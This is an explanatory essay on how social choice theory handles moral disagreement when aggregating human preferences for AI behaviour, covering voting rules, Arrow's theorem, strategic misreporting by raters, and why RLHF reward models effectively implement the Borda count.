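# Moral disagreement in preference aggregation: reporting by group, overriding the result and testing the rule

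## What is preference aggregation, and what changes when the disagreement is moral?

Preference aggregation turns many people's judgements into one collective choice or ranking. Elections, prize juries and the surveys that companies use to decide how their AI systems should behave all do this. Its formal study, social choice theory, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785, and Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Most of its theorems hold whatever reasons people have for their preferences. But when people disagree about what is right, their reasons matter because they affect what combining the answers could achieve.

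OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of this kind. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its assistant should answer contested requests. In one, a fictional manager thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants ranked four candidate answers and rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Average ratings favored both stating a clear moral objection to discrimination and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A skilled writer might partly satisfy both demands, but they conflict, and neither appears in the researchers' four-item summary of the ratings. Under that summary, the assistant should warn about legal risk, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders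 and not encourage men-only advertising.

For this request, the researchers report only whether each average was above or below zero. Those signs could come from two opposed groups or from a panel whose members mostly wanted a little of each.

### Profiles, rules and scales

A *preference profile* is the full list of everyone's rankings or ratings before anyone combines them. An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into one collective choice or ranking. We can write a profile of $n$ people as $P = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$, where $R_i$ is person $i$'s ranking, and a rule as a function $f$ with result $f(P)$. Two analysts with the same $P$ can reach opposite results if they use different rules.

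A ranking records order only. A rating also records distance, which is useful if the distances mean the same thing from one person to the next. Suppose three raters score two answers to the manager:

| Rater | Neutral answer | Objecting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Chloe | −10 | 10 |
| Total | −2 | 14 |

The neutral answer wins by majority, two to one, but the objecting answer easily wins on total rating. However, Chloe may always use the ends of a scale, so that her −10 and 10 mean what Ana would have written as −1 and 1. In that case, the neutral answer wins on total rating too, by 7 to 5. The question of whether one person's 7 means the same as another's is called the problem of *interpersonal comparability*. Any method that averages ratings across people, as OpenAI's scoring does, assumes an answer to it.

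Using only rankings avoids that assumption but can leave the majority with no consistent ranking. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes Condorcet's paradox, in which three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Information about strength of feeling could break the cycle, but only if one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. This is harder for moral views than for tastes, because many people hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is categorically forbidden and another thinks the same about restricting how people drive, an analyst who measured their views accurately might find infinite strength on both sides. The analyst could cap the scale, but that would misreport what both people believe.

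### Error, interest and moral disagreement

Some differences in a profile come from mistakes. A rater may misread the task, or wrongly believe that the law permits the manager's plan. Hitzig and colleagues removed written criteria such as "+1" and "Yes", whose writers had clearly not followed the instructions. Other differences come from personal interest. Someone who hires for a living may value blunt legal help, while a woman hoping for promotion has good reason to want the assistant to refuse to give it. *Moral disagreement* is disagreement about what ought to be done that remains when people understand the facts and the instructions in the same way.

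In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Pamela Robinson (2023) gives an example of each kind of disagreement. Alice and Bob want to see a film and disagree about whether the cinema is open. Carla wants a skiing holiday and Dan wants to snorkel. Emma thinks she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. Emma and Fred may want the holiday equally, and each may want it only if taking it is permissible, so their dispute isn't about tastes. Robinson also requires that there be a fact for Emma and Fred to be right or wrong about. The definition above doesn't require this, so a sceptic about moral facts can use it too.

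The remedies differ. Alice's and Bob's beliefs are evidence about the cinema, and anyone who already knows that it is closed can ignore Alice. Carla and Dan need a fair bargain, because no hidden truth about skiing would settle their disagreement. It isn't obvious which treatment fits Emma and Fred, and Robinson thinks this is why moral disagreement is unusually hard. Moral disagreement is also hard to spot, because a rating of −6 looks the same whether it came from a misreading, a private stake or a conviction. Telling these apart requires knowing the rater's reasons, which is a good argument for collecting them, as OpenAI did.

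### Why moral judgements are neither votes nor wellbeing scores

*Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Matthew Adler, 2016) separates three problems that share much of their mathematics. A planner may want to combine people's interests, on the principle that an outcome is better if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. An institution may let voters make a decision, and it then makes no difference whether they vote from self-interest or conscience. Or someone may combine moral preferences to find out which option is morally better. For this third problem, Adler has in mind theories on which moral facts consist in what a community of ideal (rational, well-informed and impartial) advisors would prefer.

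These problems need different inputs. To measure wellbeing, Adler would count only a person's self-interested preferences. Collecting moral judgements requires leaving out preferences that aren't impartial. A survey that just asks people which answer they prefer collects a mixture of self-interested preferences and moral judgements.

Comparability changes too. People often compare wellbeing, saying for example that curing Ron's chronic headaches would do more for him than a bigger television, or that Stanley, who has work, health and a loving family, is better off than Xavier, who is poor, depressed and alone. Adler finds no moral counterpart to these comparisons. It would be odd to defend a farming regulation on the ground that Phyllis, who believes in animal rights, gets more "moral satisfaction" from it than Francine, a sceptic, would lose. This argument relies on how people talk, and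 people also talk of caring more about one moral question than another. OpenAI used a scale to ask people about this. But how much Chloe cares is a fact about Chloe, and giving her a larger say because of it requires a further moral premise.

If strengths drop out, only rankings remain, and for rankings Adler proves an awkward theorem. Suppose that there are at least three options and that the advisors might hold any combination of rankings. Impose four conditions on the rule:

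- if every advisor strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ is better;
- if every advisor finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, then it is at least as good;
- all advisors count equally;
- the comparison of $x$ with $y$ depends only on how the advisors rank those two.

Exactly one rule, which Adler calls the Unanimity Rule, satisfies all four while always returning a consistent, though possibly incomplete, ranking. It ranks $x$ at least as good as $y$ if and only if *every* advisor does. If one advisor strictly prefers $x$ and another strictly prefers $y$, the two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

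Majority voting avoids this only if the advisors disagree in patterns that rule out Condorcet's cycles. The Borda count, which gives an option a point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, avoids it by giving up the fourth condition. Adler allows that giving it up may be reasonable, since unanimity leaves so much undecided. No survey panel is a community of ideal advisors, and the theorem doesn't settle what a company should do with 1,000 questionnaires. But it does show that anyone who wants a decisive answer from a divided panel must drop a condition, assume that the disagreement is limited, or bring back comparisons of strength.

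Adler's defence of the third condition also matters for panels. Giving advisors equal weight makes sense if their preferences *constitute* the moral facts. If their preferences were only evidence of those facts, some advisors might be more reliable than others and deserve more weight.

### Three ways of handling moral disagreement

Practical proposals divide in a similar way. Robinson imagines an all-purpose AI that makes decisions for people who disagree about morality, and sorts the proposed solutions into moral, compromise and epistemic ones.

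A moral solution starts from a moral theory or set of principles and requires little or no information about who believes what. In the crudest version, the designer picks the theory they think is true. This hardly resolves a disagreement about which theory is true, and Robinson finds almost nobody who recommends it. Gentler versions look for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, or would accept behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Actual agreement usually doesn't extend to the hard cases. Hypothetical agreement is easier to find, but people dispute what it shows. For example, self-interested people behind the veil might choose driverless cars that give passengers no special protection, but one can doubt both that they would and that it matters if most actual people want the opposite. Robinson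 would use both kinds of agreement to settle what they can, then find another method for any remaining disagreement.

Compromise solutions take the disagreement, in the form of a preference profile, as input and look for a fair or acceptable way to decide despite it. Voting is one example. Another is a proposal by Freedman and colleagues for matching kidney donors with patients. They asked people which patient characteristics should count, combined the replies into weights and put the weights into the matching algorithm. Robinson reports that AI researchers favour compromise solutions, partly because they often treat moral disagreement as a clash of preferences. But being fair between views doesn't prevent an error that most of the views share. These methods also can't guarantee that the losers will accept the result.

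An epistemic solution uses the same judgements as evidence about what is morally true. The decision-maker turns them into probabilities and then, in the most popular version, picks the option with the highest expected moral value. Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.5 that Emma and Fred have a duty to give. If neglecting a real duty has a badness of 100 and making an unnecessary gift has a badness of 5 (invented figures), keeping the money has an expected badness of 50 and giving it away 2.5, so they should give. This result depends heavily on the 100, and the decision-maker needs some basis for choosing that figure. A deeper problem is that people who disagree morally often disagree about what counts as evidence, whereas Alice and Bob agree on what would show that the cinema is open. If ethics resembles physics, polling the public may yield a folk morality about as reliable as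 folk physics.

Robinson judges moral solutions the weakest and finds no clear winner between the other two. Asking people which they prefer only moves the problem up a level. They may disagree about a seatbelt law, then about whether to settle the law by vote or by weighing evidence, and at some level the designer has to start with one method or the other. Robinson proposes starting with the method that carries the lowest *moral risk*, which combines the chance of a moral error with how much would be lost by it. Which method that is depends on the case. A compromise on healthcare that infers people's preferences from their Amazon purchases may be much riskier than an epistemic method that draws on moral philosophers' views about a right to care. With better data, the compromise may be the less risky of the two.

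This is sensible, but estimating a moral loss requires moral views, so a convinced utilitarian will rate a utilitarian machine as quite safe. The test is probably most useful for excluding designs that would be catastrophic according to some serious moral view. It often won't change people's minds about which of two tolerable designs is better.

### Choices that stay with the designer

Seth Baum argues that any designer must answer three questions before aggregating views: whose views count (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). OpenAI's survey answered all three. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They judged answers in isolation, without weighing the wider effects of a policy. To calculate the fuller version of the survey's score, Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average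 rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that sixteen people rated 5 on average. The researchers don't claim this is the best formula, and it is hard to see how the ratings themselves could reveal a better one.

How preferences are measured can matter as much as the formula for combining them. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her behaviour will speed, while one that follows her stated view of how she ought to drive will save energy. Either could be considered her true view. Letting the AI work out whom to ask and how doesn't spare designers these choices, because that process also needs a starting electorate and a starting method. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because an electorate of men voted to give it to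 them. Baum concludes that society has many possible aggregate ethical views rather than a single one to be measured.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish social aggregation, which combines people's judgements, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a single case. Their example is a platform deciding whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". One consideration favours removal (protecting children), and two favour leaving the picture up (public access and the historical record). Each option also has something against it. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, only leaving the picture up is permissible. If any unfavourable consideration rules an option out, neither is permissible.

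Baum and Slavkovik argue that a platform that polls its users instead of choosing between those tests only relocates the moral choice, and often hides it. The platform must still decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent stakeholders' views and which rule to apply. It must also decide which questions to keep out of the poll. For example, someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block nude pictures, and a majority of other users seems a poor authority on that.

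The argument shows that moral commitments are unavoidable, but some may be less contentious than others. People who disagree bitterly about the photograph may still agree that each adult should have an equal say, and Seth Baum grants that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their own views, even if it can't prevent it entirely.

The commitments are hardest to see when nobody has written the aggregation rule down. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare an AI model's answers, usually two at a time. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the first model to score well. Baum and Slavkovik class this as social choice, often implicit, since it combines many people's judgements into one scale. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts RLHF with Constitutional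 AI, a method that trains a model on a written list of principles. Someone still has to choose the principles, but the public can read and debate them more easily than thousands of separate choices by crowdworkers.

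## How do common aggregation rules treat the same disagreement?

Suppose a panel of 100 people has to set an AI assistant's policy on one contested kind of request. The assistant could permit it (P), permit it with limits (L) or refuse it (R). The panellists agree about the facts and understand the instructions, so what divides them is moral. Each rates all three policies from 0 to 10, and they form three blocs:

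| People | P | L | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 6 | 5 | 2 | P, L, R |
| 29 | 0 | 3 | 10 | R, L, P |
| 20 | 1 | 7 | 6 | L, R, P |

The 51 mildly prefer permission and would accept limits almost as happily. The 29 rate permission as low as the scale goes. The 20 want limits, but would much rather refuse than permit. Seven common rules split three ways on this profile:

| Rule | P | L | R | Choice | What it rewards |
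|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 51 | 20 | 29 | P | Number of supporters |
| Copeland (head-to-head wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | P | Majority support against each rival |
| Median rating | 6 | 5 | 2 | P | The middle panellist's approval |
| Borda count | 102 | 120 | 78 | L | Breadth of acceptance |
| Utilitarian sum (as an average) | 3.26 | 4.82 | 5.12 | R | Strength of feeling |
| Maximin (lowest rating) | 0 | 3 | 2 | L | Protection of the worst off |
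| Nash product (as a 100th root) | 0 | 4.61 | 3.97 | L | Breadth, with extra weight on low ratings |

### Counting supporters

Plurality counts only first places, so P wins with 51 even though the other 49 panellists all put P last. P has a majority here, but on a more divided panel, plurality can choose an option that most people consider the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters in which one candidate wins with 8 first places, although the other 13 voters rank that candidate last. Defenders answer that plurality is easy to run and understand, which is a fair reason to use it for a national ballot. But a survey that has already collected full rankings, as OpenAI's did, gains little by ignoring everything below first place.

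The Copeland rule uses the full rankings to compare policies two at a time. P beats both L and R by 51 to 49, while L beats R by 71 to 29. The rule selects P, which is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. The case for majority voting is especially strong when there are only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority voting is then the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters and both options equally, and responds to changed votes in the right direction, so that a single switch breaks a tie.

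With three options, though, Copeland gives P's two-vote wins the same weight as L's 42-vote win. If two of the 51 changed their minds about P and L, L would become the Condorcet winner. Hervé Moulin also proved that, with four or more options, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner will sometimes give people a better result if they don't vote. A defender can reply that a few votes can sometimes change the result under any decisive rule, and that head-to-head voting at least doesn't require guessing how strongly anybody feels.

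The median uses little of the information in the ratings. When the ratings of P are sorted from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 6, so the median is 6. The medians for L and R are 5 and 2. Each median is the rating that the 51 gave. The other 49 could all raise their ratings of L to 10 and its median would stay at 5, which is hard to accept if one collected ratings to learn how strongly people feel.

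Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who proposed choosing by median grade, see an advantage in this. A panellist who thinks P deserves 3, and sees that its median is 6, can't lower the median by writing 0 instead. A voter who cares more about which option wins than about giving each option the right grade can still sometimes gain by misreporting. The median also doesn't always pick the head-to-head winner. The encyclopedia's entry on voting methods gives an example with five voters and three candidates in which the mean, the median and head-to-head voting each pick a different candidate.

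### Rewarding breadth

Under the Borda count, L gets one point from each of the 51, one from each of the 29 and two from each of the 20, which makes 120. P gets 102 and R gets 78. L does well because nobody ranks it last. Adding each policy's votes in the head-to-head contests gives the same totals: 49 + 71 for L, 51 + 51 for P and 49 + 29 for R. Borda therefore counts all the votes a policy receives in these contests, whereas Copeland counts only how many contests it wins.

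The 29 hold exactly the reverse of the majority's ranking, so they cancel out 29 of the 51. That leaves 22 people who rank the policies P, L, R and 20 who rank them L, R, P. P wins a head-to-head vote by 22 to 20. Borda picks L, because the 22 rank L second while the 20 rank P last.

Under Borda, whether P or L wins depends on whether R is on the ballot. Without R, P would beat L by 51 to 49 under Borda too. Anyone who controls the list of options therefore has some control over the result.

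In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) explains the economist Eric Maskin's reply to this, which is that the number of options a voter places between two others is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, and a rule may reasonably use it. The 20 put R between L and P, while the 51 put P and L next to each other. The ratings agree with that evidence here, since the 20 rate L and P six points apart and the 51 rate them one point apart. But the evidence is crude, because the 29 also put L and P next to each other and rate them three points apart.

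*Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that, with more than three options, Borda is the only rule that meets Maskin's condition, respects unanimous preferences and treats voters equally. For exactly three options, as here, Gendler constructed other rules that meet all three requirements, some of them very different from Borda.

### Rewarding strength of feeling

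The utilitarian sum chooses R, which the majority ranks last and which loses both of its head-to-head contests. The totals are:

- P: 51 × 6 + 29 × 0 + 20 × 1 = 326
- L: 51 × 5 + 29 × 3 + 20 × 7 = 482
- R: 51 × 2 + 29 × 10 + 20 × 6 = 512

Replacing P with R takes four points from each of the 51, or 204 in all. It gives ten points to each of the 29 and five to each of the 20, or 390 in all. If a point means the same for everyone, the minority's strong preference outweighs the majority's mild one. The rule therefore appeals to people who worry about majorities imposing their will on those who care far more about the question.

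That condition is open to serious doubt. Scales are hard to compare, and Adler doubts whether intensity should matter at all in a moral dispute. A utilitarian can answer that ignoring intensity is no more neutral than counting it. Head-to-head voting gives a one-point preference and a ten-point preference the same weight, which also needs a defence.

One proposed fix is to charge people more for expressing stronger preferences. Under quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, casting $v$ votes costs $v^2$ dollars, so five votes cost $25. Critics object that this favours the rich. Giving everyone the same budget of credits would meet that objection, though not Adler's.

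### Protecting the worst off

Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest rating is highest. The lowest ratings are 0 for P, 3 for L and 2 for R, so it chooses L. It has the same structure as John Rawls's difference principle, which judges inequalities by how they affect the least advantaged. The number of people who give each rating makes no difference. If 99 people rated R at 10 and L at 3, and one person rated R at 2 and L at 3, maximin would still choose L.

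Defenders can soften this by applying the rule to groups instead of individuals, or by using it only to exclude policies that someone finds intolerable. The rule is also harder to justify when the ratings express moral views, because Rawls was concerned with people whose lives would go badly. The 29 people who rate permission at 0 may disapprove of it without suffering from it, so defenders need a separate argument that people who strongly disapprove of a policy deserve the same protection as people who suffer hardship.

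The Nash product multiplies the 100 ratings for each policy. Halving any one rating halves the product, so lowering one person's rating from 2 to 1 has the same effect as lowering another's from 10 to 5. This penalises low ratings without letting the lowest one alone decide the result. The rule also reduces the problem of comparing different people's scales. If one panellist doubled all three of their ratings, all three products would double and the order would stay the same.

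Under this rule, a single score of 0 vetoes a policy, however highly the other 99 people rate it. Starting the scale at 1 removes the veto, though P would still come last here, with the 100th root of its product at 2.49. The rule's behavior therefore depends heavily on where the designer sets the bottom of the scale.

### Thresholds and taking turns

Unlike the seven rules, which treat P, L and R alike before anyone votes, a *supermajority* rule keeps the existing policy unless a share larger than a simple majority, such as two thirds, votes to replace it. Suppose the panel needs 67 votes for a change. If the assistant currently permits the requests, that policy stays, since neither alternative can get more than 49 votes. If it permits them with limits, that policy stays too. If it refuses them, the panel can move to limits, with 71 votes, but not to permission, with 51. With a threshold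 of three quarters, the existing policy stays in all three cases.

So the result depends heavily on which policy is already in force, which violates May's requirement to treat options equally. This can be justified when there is a good reason to favour one side by default, as when a jury must presume a defendant innocent. A moral case for a threshold needs a similar reason, such as one policy being hard to reverse. Thresholds, which people also recommend as a protection for minorities, protect only minorities that prefer the status quo. Under a three-quarters rule, 26 people can block a change, but if permission is already in force, the rule does not help the 29 who abhor it.

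*Proportional* rules give losing groups a share of the decisions when similar questions keep coming up. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules under which voters mark the options they approve of in each round. Their basic requirement is that if a group makes up α% of the voters and its members agree in every round, they should approve of at least α% of the decisions. A stronger version also covers groups that agree in only some rounds. If 30% of voters agree in half of the rounds, they should approve of at least 15% of the decisions.

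Suppose the panel faces 100 similar cases, and each member approves of the policies they rated 5 or higher. L has 71 approvals, more than either rival, so a rule that picks the most approved policy would choose L every time, and the 29 would never get a decision they approve of. Choosing L in 71 cases and R in 29 would give every bloc at least its proportional share of decisions it approves of. The 51 would approve of 71 decisions, the 29 of 29 and the 20 of all 100.

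Sequential Phragmén decides each case as it arises, while Proportional Approval Voting requires all the cases in advance. In experiments by Chandak and colleagues, proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally across demographic groups than a single model of everyone's preferences did.

The obvious objection to taking turns is that similar cases should be treated the same way. If the assistant grants a request on Monday and refuses the same request on Tuesday, the user it refused can reasonably object. Someone who thinks granting the request is seriously wrong may take little comfort from the assistant granting it only some of the time. Taking turns seems most defensible when the cases differ, so that each group can get its way in some of the cases that matter most to it.

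An assistant can sometimes avoid taking turns when the choice is between answers rather than policies. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a rule to pick a small, representative set of answers, then combining them into one response. This suits a question about what people think of a policy, but an assistant can't both grant a request and refuse it.

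### What Arrow's theorem shows

Each rule so far has had some defect, and it is natural to ask whether a better one could avoid them all. Arrow's theorem is the best-known answer. It concerns rules that take a ranking from each person and return a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings. With ties allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three policies, so even three people can produce 2,197 profiles.
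- *Social ordering*: the result always ranks all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the result puts $x$ above $y$.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how people rank those two.

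Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Head-to-head voting fails social ordering because majorities can form a cycle. Borda fails independence, as removing R shows. Adler's Unanimity Rule also fails social ordering, because it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

The three-way split in the panel's results arises because the rules reward different things, not because of Arrow's theorem. Ordered from most to least permissive, the policies are P, L and R. Each bloc has a favourite and likes the other policies less the further they are from it, a pattern called *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always yields a consistent ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. An even number can produce ties, but this panel has none, and its majorities rank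 P above L and L above R. If every profile were like this one, head-to-head voting would satisfy Arrow's conditions, but Borda, maximin and the average would still disagree with it. Evidence that a population's preferences are free of cycles therefore doesn't settle which rule to use.

Arrow's theorem does not show that all aggregation rules are equally arbitrary. The political scientist William Riker read it as proof that a coherent "will of the people" is an illusion. Amartya Sen concluded more narrowly that rankings alone contain too little information for good social choices. Sen's reading seems closer to what Arrow proved, since a rule can fail one of Arrow's conditions and still be a sensible way to decide.

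Theorists give up independence more often than any other condition, and Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening it as the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow. Gerry Mackie argues that its name makes it sound more reasonable than it is. In the 2000 American presidential election, the condition would forbid using people's views of Ralph Nader to decide whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and so was a relevant alternative in the ordinary sense.

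Ratings lie outside Arrow's framework. With an odd number of people, choosing by median grade satisfies all five conditions, restated for grades. But this depends on people using the grades in roughly the same way. If one person's "acceptable" might be another's "excellent", grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility theorem applies. Sen similarly found that numerical measures of strength don't avoid the impossibility unless they can be compared between people. If they can, both the utilitarian sum and maximin become available, and choosing between them is an ethical question that theorems of this kind don't address.

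### When people answer strategically

The results so far assume that the panel answered honestly. Under Borda, the 51 could get a result they prefer by lying, but they would have to coordinate how many of them lied. If 20 of them moved L from second place to last, L would fall to 100 points, R would rise to 98 and P would win with 102. If all 51 did it, R, the option they like least, would win with 129. Borda reportedly replied to this kind of objection that his scheme was meant for honest people.

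Averages are easier to manipulate. If the 51 rate P at 10 and R at 0, and leave L at 5, P wins with 5.30 against 4.82 for L and 4.10 for R. The other 49 could respond by rating L at 10 and P at 0, and the 51 could then cut L to 0. P would win by 5.10 to 4.90. Once everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the average depends only on how many people are on each side and no longer reflects how strongly they feel.

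Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a comparable effect in a proposal for programming driverless cars. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that showed people an unavoidable crash and asked whom the car should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to features of the victims, such as their age. Their data covered about 1.3 million people and 18 million choices. They then averaged the weights, which a car could use to score the possible outcomes of any crash and pick the highest-scoring one.

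Feffer and colleagues model a population with a majority and a minority, each united in its views. One can picture a group's weights as an arrow of length 1, with a direction that shows how the group trades one feature off against another. The wider the angle between two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population and the arrows are at an angle $\varphi$, the average points at an angle $\delta$ away from the majority's arrow, where

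$$\tan \delta = \frac{\alpha \sin \varphi}{1 - \alpha + \alpha \cos \varphi}.$$

In their model, the minority wins a fraction $\delta / \varphi$ of the disputed cases. A minority of 30% wins about 28% of disputes when the arrows are 60° apart, 26% at 90° and 13% at 150°. When the arrows point in opposite directions, which is the greatest possible disagreement, the minority wins nothing. The minority always wins less than its share, even when everyone answers honestly.

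When a rule averages people's weights, a majority can remove the minority's remaining influence by exaggerating. Suppose that 70% of people want the car to consider only how many lives it saves, and 30% want it to consider only whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Their honest weights on lives and legality are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.7, 0.3). Now suppose the majority, who have no view about legality, report (0.90, −0.43), as if they wanted the car to aim at law-abiding pedestrians. The average becomes (0.63, 0), so legality no longer counts and the majority wins every dispute.

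Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that does this, whatever the minority reports. They also prove that if the two sides reach a stable position, where neither would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. No stable position exists if the angle between the groups' true views is at least

$$180^\circ - \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

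which is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 106° for one of 49%. Between two groups of similar size with sharply opposed views, then, each report would provoke another.

How worrying this is depends on the setting. The model lets people report their weights directly, while visitors to the Moral Machine answered 13 dilemmas in a session. To exaggerate effectively, they would also have needed to know roughly how large each group was and where the average stood. Feffer and colleagues argue that a group's members wouldn't have to conspire, since each has the same incentive, but they only sketch a proof. The result about honest answers seems more troubling for an ordinary survey, while the strategic result matters more where an organised campaign could tell its supporters how to answer.

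On a single scale, the median is the point with half of the answers on either side, which limits the effect of exaggeration. A list of weights has several scales, so there is no single order in which to line people up. Taking the median of each weight separately can fail badly. If three people each care about only one feature, and each about a different one, their weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every weight is then 0, and the car would ignore everything that anybody cares about. In the two-group model, this method removes the incentive to lie only because it gives the majority every disputed case from the start. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance from everyone's weights, but people can manipulate it by misreporting.

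Picking one person at random and using that person's weights would solve both problems. Nobody would gain by lying, and a minority of 30% would have a 30% chance of getting its way. On the panel of 100, permission would have a 51% chance of winning, refusal 29% and limits 20%. But few people would want to settle the ethics of driverless cars this way, because it leaves an important decision to luck and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

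Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a less drastic change: averaging the arrows' angles. With a minority of 30% at 90° to the majority, this *angular mean* lies 27° from the majority's arrow, compared with 23° for the ordinary average, and the minority wins exactly 30% of the disputes. They prove that, for any number of groups, the resulting rankings agree with each group on at least its proportional share of comparisons, provided that the cases are spread evenly in all directions. The guarantee assumes honest answers. In the example with legal crossings, a majority could completely cancel out the minority by tilting its report by 39°, compared with 25° under the ordinary average.

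The researchers also tested the rules on real data. In a Moral Machine sample of 137 people, the angular mean and the ordinary average pointed in almost the same direction, 0.03° apart, because the participants largely agreed. The rules diverged only when the researchers kept just the two features on which people differed most. When this test was run on 404 people's views on kidney allocation, the ordinary average matched its worst-served participant's preferences on less than 0.1% of comparisons. The angular mean raised this to about 0.8%. That is more than three times one person's proportional share, so a proportional share guarantees very little to someone whose views hardly anyone else holds.

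## How does training an AI model on human comparisons settle disagreement?

Developers who train a model by RLHF seldom choose a voting rule, but the training procedure acts as one, which in the simplest case is the Borda count. Choices that look purely technical, such as how to clean the data or what form the reward model takes, can change the rule or make its guarantees fail.

### From comparisons to a trained model

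RLHF begins with annotators choosing between two responses to a prompt. The developer pools their choices to train a reward model, without including who made each choice.

The developer then fits the reward model. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and assumes that the chance of someone preferring $y$ to $z$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

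$$P(y \text{ beats } z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. This is a sensible way to estimate one person's preferences from slightly inconsistent comparisons, but with many people it treats their disagreements as one person's inconsistencies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted scores as those of a "mythical" user.

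Finally, the developer trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of each response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is its old probability and $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With a large $k$, a small difference in score becomes a large difference in behaviour.

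### Why the scores follow the Borda count

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and *free scores*, which means the developer can change one response's score without changing any other's. The setting is one prompt and a fixed list of responses, where every pair is equally likely to be compared and $p(y,z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$.

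1. The best-fitting scores minimise the loss $-\sum_{y \neq z} p(y,z) \log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, which is large when the model gives low probabilities to the choices people made.
2. If the developer raises $r(y)$ slightly and leaves the other scores alone, the loss changes at the rate $\sum_{z \neq y} \big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - p(y,z)\big]$.
3. At the best fit this rate is zero for every $y$, so $\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) = \sum_{z \neq y} p(y,z)$. The model therefore predicts the right total of wins for each response, though it may be wrong about individual contests.
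4. The right-hand side is the Borda count divided by the number of people, because each person gives $y$ a point for each response they rank below it.
5. Now add ½ to both sides, as if $y$ had also tied with itself. The left side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ adds up over the whole list. This function is the same for every response and always rises with $t$. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

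Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the third step to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking chess players in the 1920s. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell stated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They treat disagreement between annotators as one kind of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. They also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under Borda.

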